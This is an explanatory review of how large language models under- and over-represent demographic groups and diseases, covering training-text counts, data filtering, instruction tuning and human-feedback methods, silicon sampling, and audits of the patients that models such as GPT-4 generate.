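# Skewed coverage of demographic groups and health conditions in large language models, and the effect of instruction tuning and human feedback on what they generate

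## What it means for a language model to represent a population

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and then adjust them to work as assistants. In the past few years, researchers and companies have also begun using them to stand in for groups of people. For example, a political scientist describes a voter to the model and records which candidate the "voter" picks, or a medical school generates invented patients for students to practise on. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, link the demand for simulated patients to Britain's plan to double its medical school places to 15,000 a year by 2031 while clinical placements run short. An organisation that cannot share its real medical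 records may also generate synthetic health data, which are made-up records intended to have the same statistical patterns as the real ones.

For any of this to work, the invented people must resemble some real population when taken together, as well as being believable individually. There are two general reasons to expect that they won't. First, web text contains far more about some groups and illnesses than about others. Second, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changes how often each possible answer appears.

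### From next-word probabilities to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". A persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of person to answer as, likewise shifts the probabilities of the text that follows. A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it gives to all the possible answers.

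A base model has had only this training in text prediction. The Olmo models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything that goes into them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a second of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a third of long documents. The second stage deliberately includes examples of instructions and worked reasoning. A current "base" model therefore no longer reflects only the web, which matters when comparing a model before and after tuning.

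Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the answers the developers want. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and more selective body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained that OpenAI wanted this step because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. They used about 13,000 training prompts, with demonstrations from a team of contractors.

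Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgements of answers rather than on example answers. The language model produces several answers to a prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score r. The scores are typically fitted so that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so an answer that is one point ahead should be preferred about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The ideal balance between the two multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023)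 describes the effect as adapting the distribution of text so that people rate it more highly. It also notes that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one.

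What is called human feedback no longer comes entirely from people. Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on more than two million demonstrations, with answers largely generated by other models. They built preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, with no person comparing the two. A final round of reinforcement learning used automatic checks and a model as judge.

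None of these methods aims to reproduce a population, which is sensible for an assistant. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good assistant should have learned that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. In a simulated survey about that belief, though, half of the respondents should express the misconception.

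### Why one convincing answer proves nothing

Suppose a language model writes a vignette, the short patient description that medical teachers use, about a Black woman in her thirties with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can affect almost any organ. Nothing is wrong with this vignette, since such patients are common. Any problem appears only when the same prompt produces much the same woman 900 times out of 1,000.

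Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each for each of 18 diagnoses. They calculated that the resulting 1,000 cases per diagnosis were enough to detect a gap of seven percentage points with 80% power. A doctor who checks a model's work one patient at a time cannot see such a gap, as co-author Emily Alsentzer told Medical Xpress (2023).

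Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number between 1 and 100. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls. Each 42 is a valid answer on its own, so the skew is visible only across repeated calls. They also told the model to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A all 200 times. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. A model's ability to describe a distribution is therefore not evidence that its own answers follow that distribution.

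Raising the temperature, the usual suggestion, helps only if the differences between the answers' scores are modest. Temperature is a setting that divides all the scores before the software converts them into probabilities, which shrinks the differences between them. On some prompts, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of more than 14 between the two highest-scoring answers, which means odds of over a million to one. Bringing a gap of 14 down to 70/30 would take a temperature near 17, but the interface's maximum is 2.

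The same thing happens with simulated people. The team took 100 pairings of a persona with an opinion question and ran each pairing 50 times. In 57 pairings, the answer never changed. A researcher who runs each persona once, as is standard, would see a varied set of plausible answers and could not tell that repeated runs often give the same answer.

### Four faults behind one word

"Under-represented" can mean at least four different things, and a model can have one of these faults without the others.

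The simplest form of skew is thin coverage, where the training text contains little about a group, or little about that group in connection with an illness. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) measured this by counting how often keywords for 89 diseases occur near keywords for demographic groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that several open models trained on. These counts describe the text, not a model. They may not even describe what a given model trained on, since developers filter their sources and repeat documents they rate highly.

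Low accuracy about a group is a separate problem, in which the prompt names the group but the model's output doesn't match what its members think or experience. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predicted answers with those of real survey participants and found that the predictions were least accurate for groups defined by religion or ideology. Researchers use "steerability" to mean how well a model takes on a requested perspective. A large amount of text about a group doesn't guarantee steerability, because outsiders may have written much of it.

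A model can also misrepresent a population by generating cases in the wrong proportions. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, GPT-4 generated 1,000 patients with heart failure, and 901 of them were men, though men make up about half of real patients. Because shares add up to 100%, the men's surplus of about 40 points equals the women's shortfall, so it makes little sense to treat only the shortfall as an error. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, score both over-representation and under-representation. In their illustration, if Black patients made up 60% of a model's HIV cases and 40% of real ones, the error would be +20 points. Over-representation is also harmful, since it can teach students to expect a disease in one kind of patient and overlook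 it in others.

It seems fair for a single vignette to describe a prototypical patient, since a teacher who asks for one case of sarcoidosis may well want the typical one. That reason does not justify a cohort in which every patient is the prototype. Docking and colleagues suggest that models may be producing prototypes where a researcher wanted a representative sample.

Too little variation within a group is the easiest of the four faults to miss. Veenhuizen and O'Malley asked two OpenAI models for 250 British patients each. One produced only nine different full names, and nobody under 25 or over 56. Its ratio of men to women was also badly off, but correcting that would still have left a cohort of near-duplicates. The other model matched the census share of White British people exactly, at 74.4%, but the study's name-based classifier placed none of its patients in any Asian or Black group.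 Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's output concentrates on a few answers more than the target population's answers do. Variance compression is a milder and more general fault, in which simulated answers vary less than the human answers they should match.

### Prevalence and case mix

Calling a share wrong requires knowing the right share, and people often confuse two measures when deciding what that is. Prevalence is the proportion of a group that has a condition. Case mix is the proportion of people with the condition who belong to each group.

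If a group makes up 13% of the population and has three times everyone else's risk of a disease, it accounts for about 31% of patients. For example, if the risk is 3% inside the group and 1% outside it, a population of 100,000 has 390 patients among the group's 13,000 members and 870 among the other 87,000 people. A model that drew its patients in proportion to the general population would give 13%, which is too low. A model that treated "three times the risk" as three patients from the group for every one outside it would give 75%, which is much too high but looks like medical knowledge.

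Sarcoidosis in the United States is close to this example. *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology* (Hena, 2020) cites a prevalence of 141.4 per 100,000 among Black Americans and 49.8 among White Americans, a ratio of about 2.8. If everyone who is not Black had the White rate, Black patients would make up roughly 30% of cases. Hispanic and Asian Americans have even lower rates, so the actual share should be somewhat higher, though it is still far below 100%.

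Researchers use these terms loosely. Zack and colleagues write of "prevalence" when they compare the racial make-up of generated cases with that of real ones, which is case mix. Chen and colleagues use actual prevalence, measured as rates per 10,000 people in each group. Veenhuizen and O’Malley compare their patients with the census, which measures neither case mix nor prevalence, and people who need a doctor are older on average than the general population. Readers can infer little about the gap against one of these benchmarks from the gap against another.

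### Measuring distance and spread

Two measures recur throughout this research, total variation distance and entropy. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each answer, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers, in bits, where p is the probability of each answer. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely.

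Suppose 70% of real respondents answer yes to a question and 30% answer no.

| Source of answers | Yes | No | Distance from survey | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model B | 30% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Model C | 60% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.97 |

Neither a model's distance from the survey nor the amount of disagreement in its answers is enough alone to show how well it represents the population. Model A is closer to the survey than Model B and has the right majority answer, even though its answers show no disagreement. Model B has exactly the right amount of disagreement, but the wrong majority answer.

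A model's score should also be compared with that of blind guessing. Hu and colleagues base their score on total variation distance, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for an even split across the options. Here, an even split is 0.20 from the survey, while model A, which picked the majority answer every time, is 0.30 from it. In the simplest version of the score, model A gets 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.20), or −50, which is worse than an even split.

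### Silicon sampling

Argyle and colleagues gave the idea of replacing survey respondents with a language model its best-known name, "silicon sampling", in a 2023 paper in *Political Analysis*. They worked with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. They started from the objection that internet users are not a cross-section of any country, so there is no reason to expect a model of their writing to be one.

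They split the problem into how people of each background vote and how common each background is. The overall share of people who vote a certain way is the sum, over all backgrounds B, of P(vote | B) × P(B). The model's own mix of backgrounds, P(B), is skewed, so they replaced it with real backgrounds from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. For each respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory covering things like race, age, party and church attendance, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence saying who the respondent voted for. This corrects the error that the skewed mix causes in the overall share, but it doesn't improve accuracy or variation within a group. Those depend on P(vote | B), and the paper states that the method works only as far as the model gets that part right. It calls this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning how closely the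 patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in real groups.

GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% for 2012, against 40.4% in the survey. For 2016 it was 43.2% against 47.7%, and for 2020, after the model's training text ended, 47.2% against 41.2%. GPT-3's prediction matched the individual respondent's vote in 85% to 89% of cases. Agreement was much lower among independents who leaned to neither party, at 53% in 2020, which is hardly better than chance. In another test, people read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans and judged 61.7% of the human-written lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans.

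Argyle and colleagues' claim was narrower than its later reputation. They confined it to US politics and public opinion, expected whole distributions to match rather than individuals, and mainly proposed using silicon samples to try out hypotheses before paying for human samples. Their vote comparison is also a limited test of variation, because they counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote. This tests whether the model leans the right way for each kind of voter but discards how strongly it leans. They also used GPT-3, which had not been through the post-training that nearly all current models have. Later tests are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person (2026)* cites a review of 25 studies that found good fidelity for some outcomes and distorted groups in others, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling (2026)* found that samples from GPT-5.4 still diverged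 meaningfully from human ones.

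## Counts of groups and diseases in training text, and what models take from them

Most open collections of training text draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers can count the people these pages mention, though no census exists of the people who wrote them. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of roughly 103,000 English documents each from the archive's August 2024 snapshot and matched the names in them to Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. The average sample had about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. Men made up 79% of those mentions, and Western men alone 67%. The method adds to the skew, because Wikidata lists more men than women and more Westerners than other people, and anyone without an entry isn't counted. But the method alone seems unlikely to produce a ratio of nearly four to one.

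### What filters remove

Developers discard much of this text before training. Some filters remove harmful content, using a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a small model trained to recognise abuse. Others select for quality. Developers typically train a classifier to tell a trusted source such as Wikipedia from random web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the trusted source.

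The best-known word list for filtering training text is the one used for C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces the list to an attempt to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. C4 excludes any document that contains a listed word, and "sex" is on the list, so the filter can remove health advice along with pornography.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on their samples. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers mostly showed the same pattern, but removed less than 1% of any group's mentions. The two quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The stricter one, which favours pages like those Reddit users upvoted, removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of the mentions of Western women.

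The paper concludes that filtering hurts women most. It sets the quality filters aside because they are poor at detecting harmful text. That is a fair test of a harm filter, but it is a poor guide to what ends up in the training data. Men had a large majority of mentions before any filtering, and word lists barely change it. Applying the published percentages to the published counts shows that the word list lowers women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the stricter quality filter raises it to 24.7%.

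Filtering can remove a far larger share of a smaller group's text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many but not all Black Americans speak. Their classifier found 447,032 such documents in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, compared with about 8% of all documents. They also tried 16 newer filters on web texts, and 13 were more likely to discard texts in African American Language than texts in the English associated with White Americans.

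African American Language remains in only 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, and 0.18% in its successor, which has had relatively little filtering. These figures shouldn't be compared with Black Americans' 12% share of the US population, since people who speak African American Language also write in mainstream English, and much of the web isn't American. The classifier is also unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of the language in 45% of the texts with the lowest confidence scores, but only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The checkers thought 51% of the C4 texts that did have the features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media, so a model trained on this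 text learns partly from imitations.

A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers four filters and includes gender identity and region. It compares only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so its percentages are not removal rates for ordinary text. The C4 word list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a slight difference in the other direction, flagging 3.5% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This suggests the filters are crude, but the panel was very small, and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

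Quality filters also keep text from some writers more often than from others. According to a summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter for GPT-3 more often rated text from larger, wealthier and urban schools as high quality. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on website creators' descriptions of themselves and found that removal rates differed by topic and region.

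Researchers can only guess how far any of this applies to the leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had largely stopped publishing their filters. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, describes the filtering in a few general sentences.

### How much text a disease gets

Filters also remove some medical text. In the 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. But more of the skew probably comes from what people choose to write about.

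Chen and colleagues published figures for 15 common conditions that can be used to roughly compare how often each is mentioned in training text with how common it is. The table below adds up each disease's mentions in the Pile within 250 tokens of a word for men or for women, and compares the total with the average of the male and female rates in US health surveys.

| Condition | Mentions near a gender word | People affected per 10,000 | Mentions for each person per 10,000 |
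|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 493,598 | 305 | 1,618 |
| Diabetes | 806,501 | 955 | 845 |
| Mental illness | 966,537 | 2,265 | 427 |
| Hypertension | 501,536 | 2,570 | 195 |
| Arthritis | 250,639 | 2,130 | 118 |
| Deafness | 51,062 | 1,540 | 33 |

Heart attack gets almost 50 times as much text as deafness, relative to the number of people who have each. Part of this gap is reasonable, since heart attacks kill people and a count of those affected leaves out the dead. Wording also contributes, because the 15% rate for deafness must include people who are hard of hearing, few of whom would use the word "deafness". The most extreme case in the data is "visual anomalies", which has 909 mentions for a problem that affects about 12% of people, most likely because hardly anyone uses that phrase. Dramatic and much-researched diseases do seem to get more coverage than common, disabling ones, but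 keyword counts can't measure how much more.

Medical abbreviations show the gap between web text and hospital work more clearly. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (*Diagnosing our datasets*, 2025) picked 100 abbreviations from one hospital's discharge notes and estimated how many documents in three open collections use each one in its medical sense. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the notes and in about 12 documents in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. "GBM", for the rare brain cancer glioblastoma, appears 1,824 times in the notes and in about 204,000 Dolma documents. Across all 100 terms, the rank correlation between the two counts was 0.15, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

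Models tend to be less accurate where these gaps occur. On a separate set of abbreviations, Jia and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 between the number of relevant documents and a model's accuracy. Larger models did better on terms that appear in few documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model tested that got AVSS right, and it scored 96% on the whole set. That model dates from October 2024, so thin coverage is probably a minor problem for the best current models, at least for simple facts that appear somewhere on the web.

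Rare diseases are a harder case because even a deliberate search finds little text on each one. *Decoding Rarity* (2025) gives the official definitions of a rare disease as one that affects fewer than one person in 2,000 in the European Union, or fewer than 200,000 people nationwide in the United States. There are more than 7,000 such diseases. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) gathered textbooks, guidelines and encyclopedia articles in several languages, which yielded 35,722 entries on 6,820 diseases, or about five per disease.

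Models do badly on rare diseases. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt supplied the relevant symptoms. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), small models scored 0.7% to 4.6% on cases of the very rarest diseases, while a system that retrieves matching records scored about 24%.

There is only indirect evidence that the accuracy gap between the rarest diseases and less rare ones comes from a shortage of training text. When *One Score, Two Decisions* compares diseases from the two groups that have the same number of cases in its own collection, the gap shrinks only from 0.159 to 0.151. If case counts reflected how often a disease appeared in a model's training text, something other than exposure would have to explain the gap. But they may not, because the less rare group includes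 a few diseases that every medical textbook covers, and the researchers could not measure what the models were trained on. In April 2025, *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* called the effect of rarely mentioned biomedical knowledge on language models "largely unexplored".

### Groups and diseases together

To learn which groups get which diseases, a model would need text that mentions the two together, and separate counts of each don't measure this. Cross-Care, a study of the Pile by Chen and colleagues, is the main attempt to trace that link from text to model. Two doctors drew up its keywords, which cover six racial or ethnic groups, three genders and the 89 diseases. The team counted a match when a disease word fell within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of a group word. The choice of window did not change which group ranked first.

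White people were the most mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases, usually followed by Black and then Hispanic people. Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders were the least mentioned for almost every disease. Men were mentioned more often than women for 59 diseases.

The team searched for actual US rates of every disease by group, but the sources differed so much in date, area and detail that the team kept only the 15 diseases with standard federal statistics. Indigenous Americans have the highest rate for ten of those 15. The table lists their rate of chronic kidney disease as zero and their rate of diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, as by far the highest of any group. The zero is almost certainly a missing value, but it is ranked as the lowest rate.

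Raw counts of mentions reflect case mix, or each group's share of patients, while rates per 10,000 measure prevalence within each group. A small group will have few mentions even in a text that describes every patient in the country exactly once. The group with the highest rates nearly always has the fewest mentions, but this mismatch alone doesn't show that the text underrepresents it. The next table gives estimates of each group's share of diabetes patients, calculated by multiplying its diabetes rate by its share of the US population.

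| Group | Rate per 10,000 | Estimated share of US patients | Share of diabetes mentions in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 50% | 48% |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 25% | 9% |
| Black | 1,310 | 16% | 27% |
| Asian | 1,140 | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 2% | 5% |

The estimate is rough, since the rates are adjusted for age and the Pile isn't purely American, but it changes which groups look underrepresented. White people's share of mentions roughly matches their share of patients. Indigenous people have the fewest mentions, but more than their share of patients would suggest. Hispanic people are clearly underrepresented, with about a third of the mentions they would have if mentions were proportional to patients.

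### Raw counts and relative shares

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) came from a team that overlapped with Cross-Care's and appeared in the same month, May 2024, but its result seems to contradict Cross-Care's. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues searched RedPajama for the 18 diseases that Zack and colleagues had used to test GPT-4, and reported that the text greatly over-mentions Black people. They counted a group word if it fell within 50 words of a disease word. The table compares their figures with shares calculated from Cross-Care's counts for its 15 diseases.

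| Group | Pile, 15 diseases | RedPajama, 18 diseases | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 49% | 38% | 58% |
| Black | 30% | 46% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 8% | 19% |
| Asian | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Indigenous | 4% | 2% | 0.7% |

Much of the contradiction disappears when both results are expressed as shares. In the Pile, White people have the most mentions, and Black people's share of mentions is about two and a half times their share of the population. In both collections, Hispanic people's share of mentions is less than half their share of the population.

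A change of denominator cannot explain one remaining difference between the two studies. In RedPajama, Black people are mentioned more often than White people even in the raw count. The choice of diseases probably explains part of this, since the 18 include sarcoidosis, lupus and HIV, which medical writers often discuss in connection with Black patients. The two studies also used different texts, keyword lists and windows.

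Hansen and colleagues suggest that the Black share is high because writers often assume a patient is White and mention race only when the patient isn't. Only 8% of the disease mentions in RedPajama had a racial term nearby, compared with 43% that had a gender term. If they are right, most text about White patients never uses the word "White", and a count of racial terms mainly measures when writers think race is worth mentioning. They also warn against treating population shares as the ideal, because text in exact proportion to the population would contain almost nothing about groups as small as Pacific Islanders.

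Keyword matching adds another uncertainty because it counts irrelevant uses, such as "white" in "white blood cells" or "black" in phrases about colour. Chen and colleagues tried software that labels what a word refers to, but dropped it because it was too slow for a collection of this size. The errors could be large. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a project that collects online discussion of social groups, 51% of sampled comments selected as being about race were still irrelevant after a first classifier had screened them, compared with 5.5% for age. More elaborate filtering and retraining reduced the error for race to 6.7%.

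The 51% figure doesn't carry over directly to medical text, which has its own vocabulary, but we can calculate how much error Cross-Care's ranking could tolerate. For diabetes, if every Black match were correct, 43% of the White matches would have to be false for Black people to rank first. For mental illness, just over 20% would be enough. White people's lead for 87 of 89 diseases is therefore less secure than it sounds, but the shortage of Hispanic mentions is too large for errors in matching "white" and "black" to explain easily.

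### From counts to a model's rankings

To find out what models had learned, Chen and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates with gaps for a disease and a group, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients". They filled in every combination and recorded each model's raw scores, or logits. For each disease, they then ranked the groups by their average score across the templates.

They compared rankings with Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every possible pair of groups and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

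τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. For diabetes, the Pile's raw counts and the real rates agree on the order of only one of the ten pairs that five groups make, Black above Asian, so tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. But the proportional text imagined above, with every US patient described once, would also score low, at −0.4, because its counts would reflect the size of each group.

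No model's ranking came close to the real rates. Across all the models and four languages, tau ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. For gender, real rates were available only for men and women, so there is one pair per disease, and the score is the number of diseases a model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by 15. Men have the higher rate for nine of the 15 diseases, so a model that always ranked men first would score (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20. Many of the published scores are exactly 0.20 or −0.20. The maximum of 0.33 means ten correct out of 15, one more than a model would get by always ranking men first.

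Pythia and Mamba, two families of small models, give the most informative comparison with the text because they trained only on the Pile. They reproduced its co-occurrence counts only loosely, which suggests that models do not simply absorb such counts. Their rankings were usually closer to the Pile's counts than to the real rates, especially for gender, but agreement on the top racial group was poor. The counts put Indigenous people second from last for 86 diseases, while the models nearly always put Hispanic people there. For gender, the larger models followed the Pile less closely than the smaller ones did. The match was no better for diseases with more mentions, so a lack of text does not seem to be the only cause of the mismatch.

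The test itself is probably one reason for the weak match. The Llama 3 models ranked Asian patients first for all 89 diseases in English, and Black patients first for all 89 in French. Medical associations can't explain a top rank that is the same for every disease but changes with the language. A sentence's score depends partly on how natural the word for a group is in that position, whatever the disease, and the ranking method doesn't remove this effect. Subtracting each group's average score across all diseases would have left the disease-specific part.

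The templates also mix claims about case mix with claims about prevalence. "Diabetes patients are usually White" describes the makeup of the patient population and is roughly true for the United States, while "Diabetes is more common in White patients" compares rates between groups and is false. A well-informed model should therefore rank the groups differently in the two sentences, but the method averages the rankings. Rankings from different templates agreed fairly well, with average correlations between 0.41 and 0.92 depending on the model. This suggests that they are not just noise, but a fixed preference for one group word would produce the same agreement.

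Another reason is that proximity is a poor measure of what a passage means. Jia and colleagues got much stronger correlations partly because they used GPT-4o to discard irrelevant matches from samples of the documents. With unfiltered counts, their correlations fell from 0.56–0.72 to 0.44–0.66. They also asked models about 12 debunked or disputed medical claims, such as magnets curing arthritis. A model's tendency to endorse a claim followed the proportion of documents supporting it more closely than the number. Twelve claims are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that models respond to the balance of views on a topic in their training text, which a raw count doesn't capture.

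Hansen and colleagues also found mixed results for GPT-4. For several diseases, the patients it invented were skewed in the same direction as the text, but much more strongly. For tuberculosis, it over-represented Hispanic patients, even though the text under-represents them.

### What tuning changed in Cross-Care

Chen and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions. The table shows their English results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The middle columns give the number of diseases, out of 89, for which each version ranked Black or White patients first.

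| Version of Llama 2 70B | Black first | White first | Race tau | Gender tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 19 | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| Instruction tuning (Tulu 2) | 65 | 24 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO (Tulu 2 DPO) | 54 | 34 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| RLHF (Llama 2 Chat) | 86 | 3 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| More pretraining on medical text (Meditron) | 60 | 29 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

For race, tuning changed which group the models ranked first but hardly changed accuracy. According to the paper's text, every method made Llama 2 less likely to rank Black patients first, but its own table shows that RLHF increased the number of diseases for which it did so from 70 to 86. Mistral 7B, a smaller model from the French company Mistral, changed more sharply. Its base version ranked Black patients first for 51 diseases, and an instruction-tuned version did so for only two. Yet tau moved only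 from −0.20 to −0.13, because most of the ranking below first place stayed the same.

On gender, every tuned version of Llama 2 scored higher than the base model. The base model got only three of the 15 diseases right and the tuned versions got between five and ten, but always answering "women" would get six and always answering "men" would get nine. The gain also did not carry over to other languages. With Chinese templates, the RLHF version fell from 0.07 to −0.60 and put non-binary people first for 88 of the 89 diseases.

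More surprisingly, medical pretraining barely helped. Meditron was trained on a large amount of additional medical literature and did learn from it. On the hospital abbreviations, Jia and colleagues measured 81% for the 70-billion-parameter Meditron and 73% for Llama 2. But Meditron's race score in Cross-Care rose only from −0.17 to −0.14. Medical papers define terms but seldom report how common a disease is in each group, and papers that study one group add mentions of it regardless of how common the disease is there. None of the tuning methods aims at population rates either, so there was little reason to expect them to supply the missing knowledge. These results also concern only how models rank groups. Measuring how tuning affects the variety of their answers requires comparing what they generate.

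### How far the results apply to newer models

Cross-Care tested only models downloaded before April 2024, the newest of which was Llama 3. It excluded models available only through a company's interface because the test needs their raw scores. Current models are far more capable and train on different text, so Cross-Care's scores shouldn't be quoted as a description of them. The method would still work on today's open-weight models, but no one appears to have rerun it.

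The closest newer test, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), is broader in scope. It uses large US datasets to check whether models know how characteristics, including disease risk, are distributed in the population, and concludes that the models of late 2025 did not. Asking the models directly about the population avoids some of the problems with Cross-Care's templates. The paper doesn't examine training text, so it can't show why the models lack this knowledge.

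Psychiatric cases also give reason to doubt that counts alone determine what a model produces. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models almost always assigned these cases to women, though depression and anxiety affect only 1.5 to 2 times as many women as men. In the Pile, mental illness appears near words for men more often than near words for women (514,463 times against 452,074). The models were trained on other text as well, but a prediction based only on these counts would have been that they lean towards men.

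## Audits of the patients that models invent

Researchers audit the patients a model invents by asking it hundreds of times for a patient with a named disease, then comparing the demographics of the invented patients with those of real ones. Neither counts of training text nor ranking tests such as Cross-Care show which patients a model writes about.

Zack and colleagues set the pattern for most later audits. One of their ten prompts begins "Compose a brief presentation of a patient presenting with [CONDITION]". Another begins "I am a medical educator", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT perpetuates racial and gender biases*. The prompts ask for demographic details, which doctors normally give when they present a case. The 18 diagnoses include some that affect all groups about equally, such as COVID-19; some with known biological links to race or sex, such as sarcoidosis; and some that people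 associate with geography or poverty, such as tuberculosis.

Software then picks out each patient's race and sex. For example, the software in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) looked for a "Race:" label, searched for keywords if that failed, and set aside unclear records for a person to check.

The last step compares the counts with those expected from US studies, usually with a chi-square statistic:

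χ² = sum over groups of (observed − expected)² / expected

With 1,000 patients per disease, this test also flags gaps that are too small to matter, so the gap in percentage points is more informative than the p-value. The real shares are uncertain too. The rates that Hena cites imply that roughly 30% of US sarcoidosis patients are Black, while *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of health-care use that puts the share at 37.6%. A gap of less than ten points may therefore come from the choice of benchmark.

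### GPT-4 as the starting point

In their published audit, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 made the sarcoidosis patient Black in 966 of 1,000 vignettes, female in 835 and a Black woman in 810. If the model had chosen race and sex independently, it would have produced about 807 Black women, so the 810 seems to result from two separate skews. About 64% of real sarcoidosis patients are women, so GPT-4 overrepresented women by about 20 percentage points. It overrepresented Black patients by about 60.

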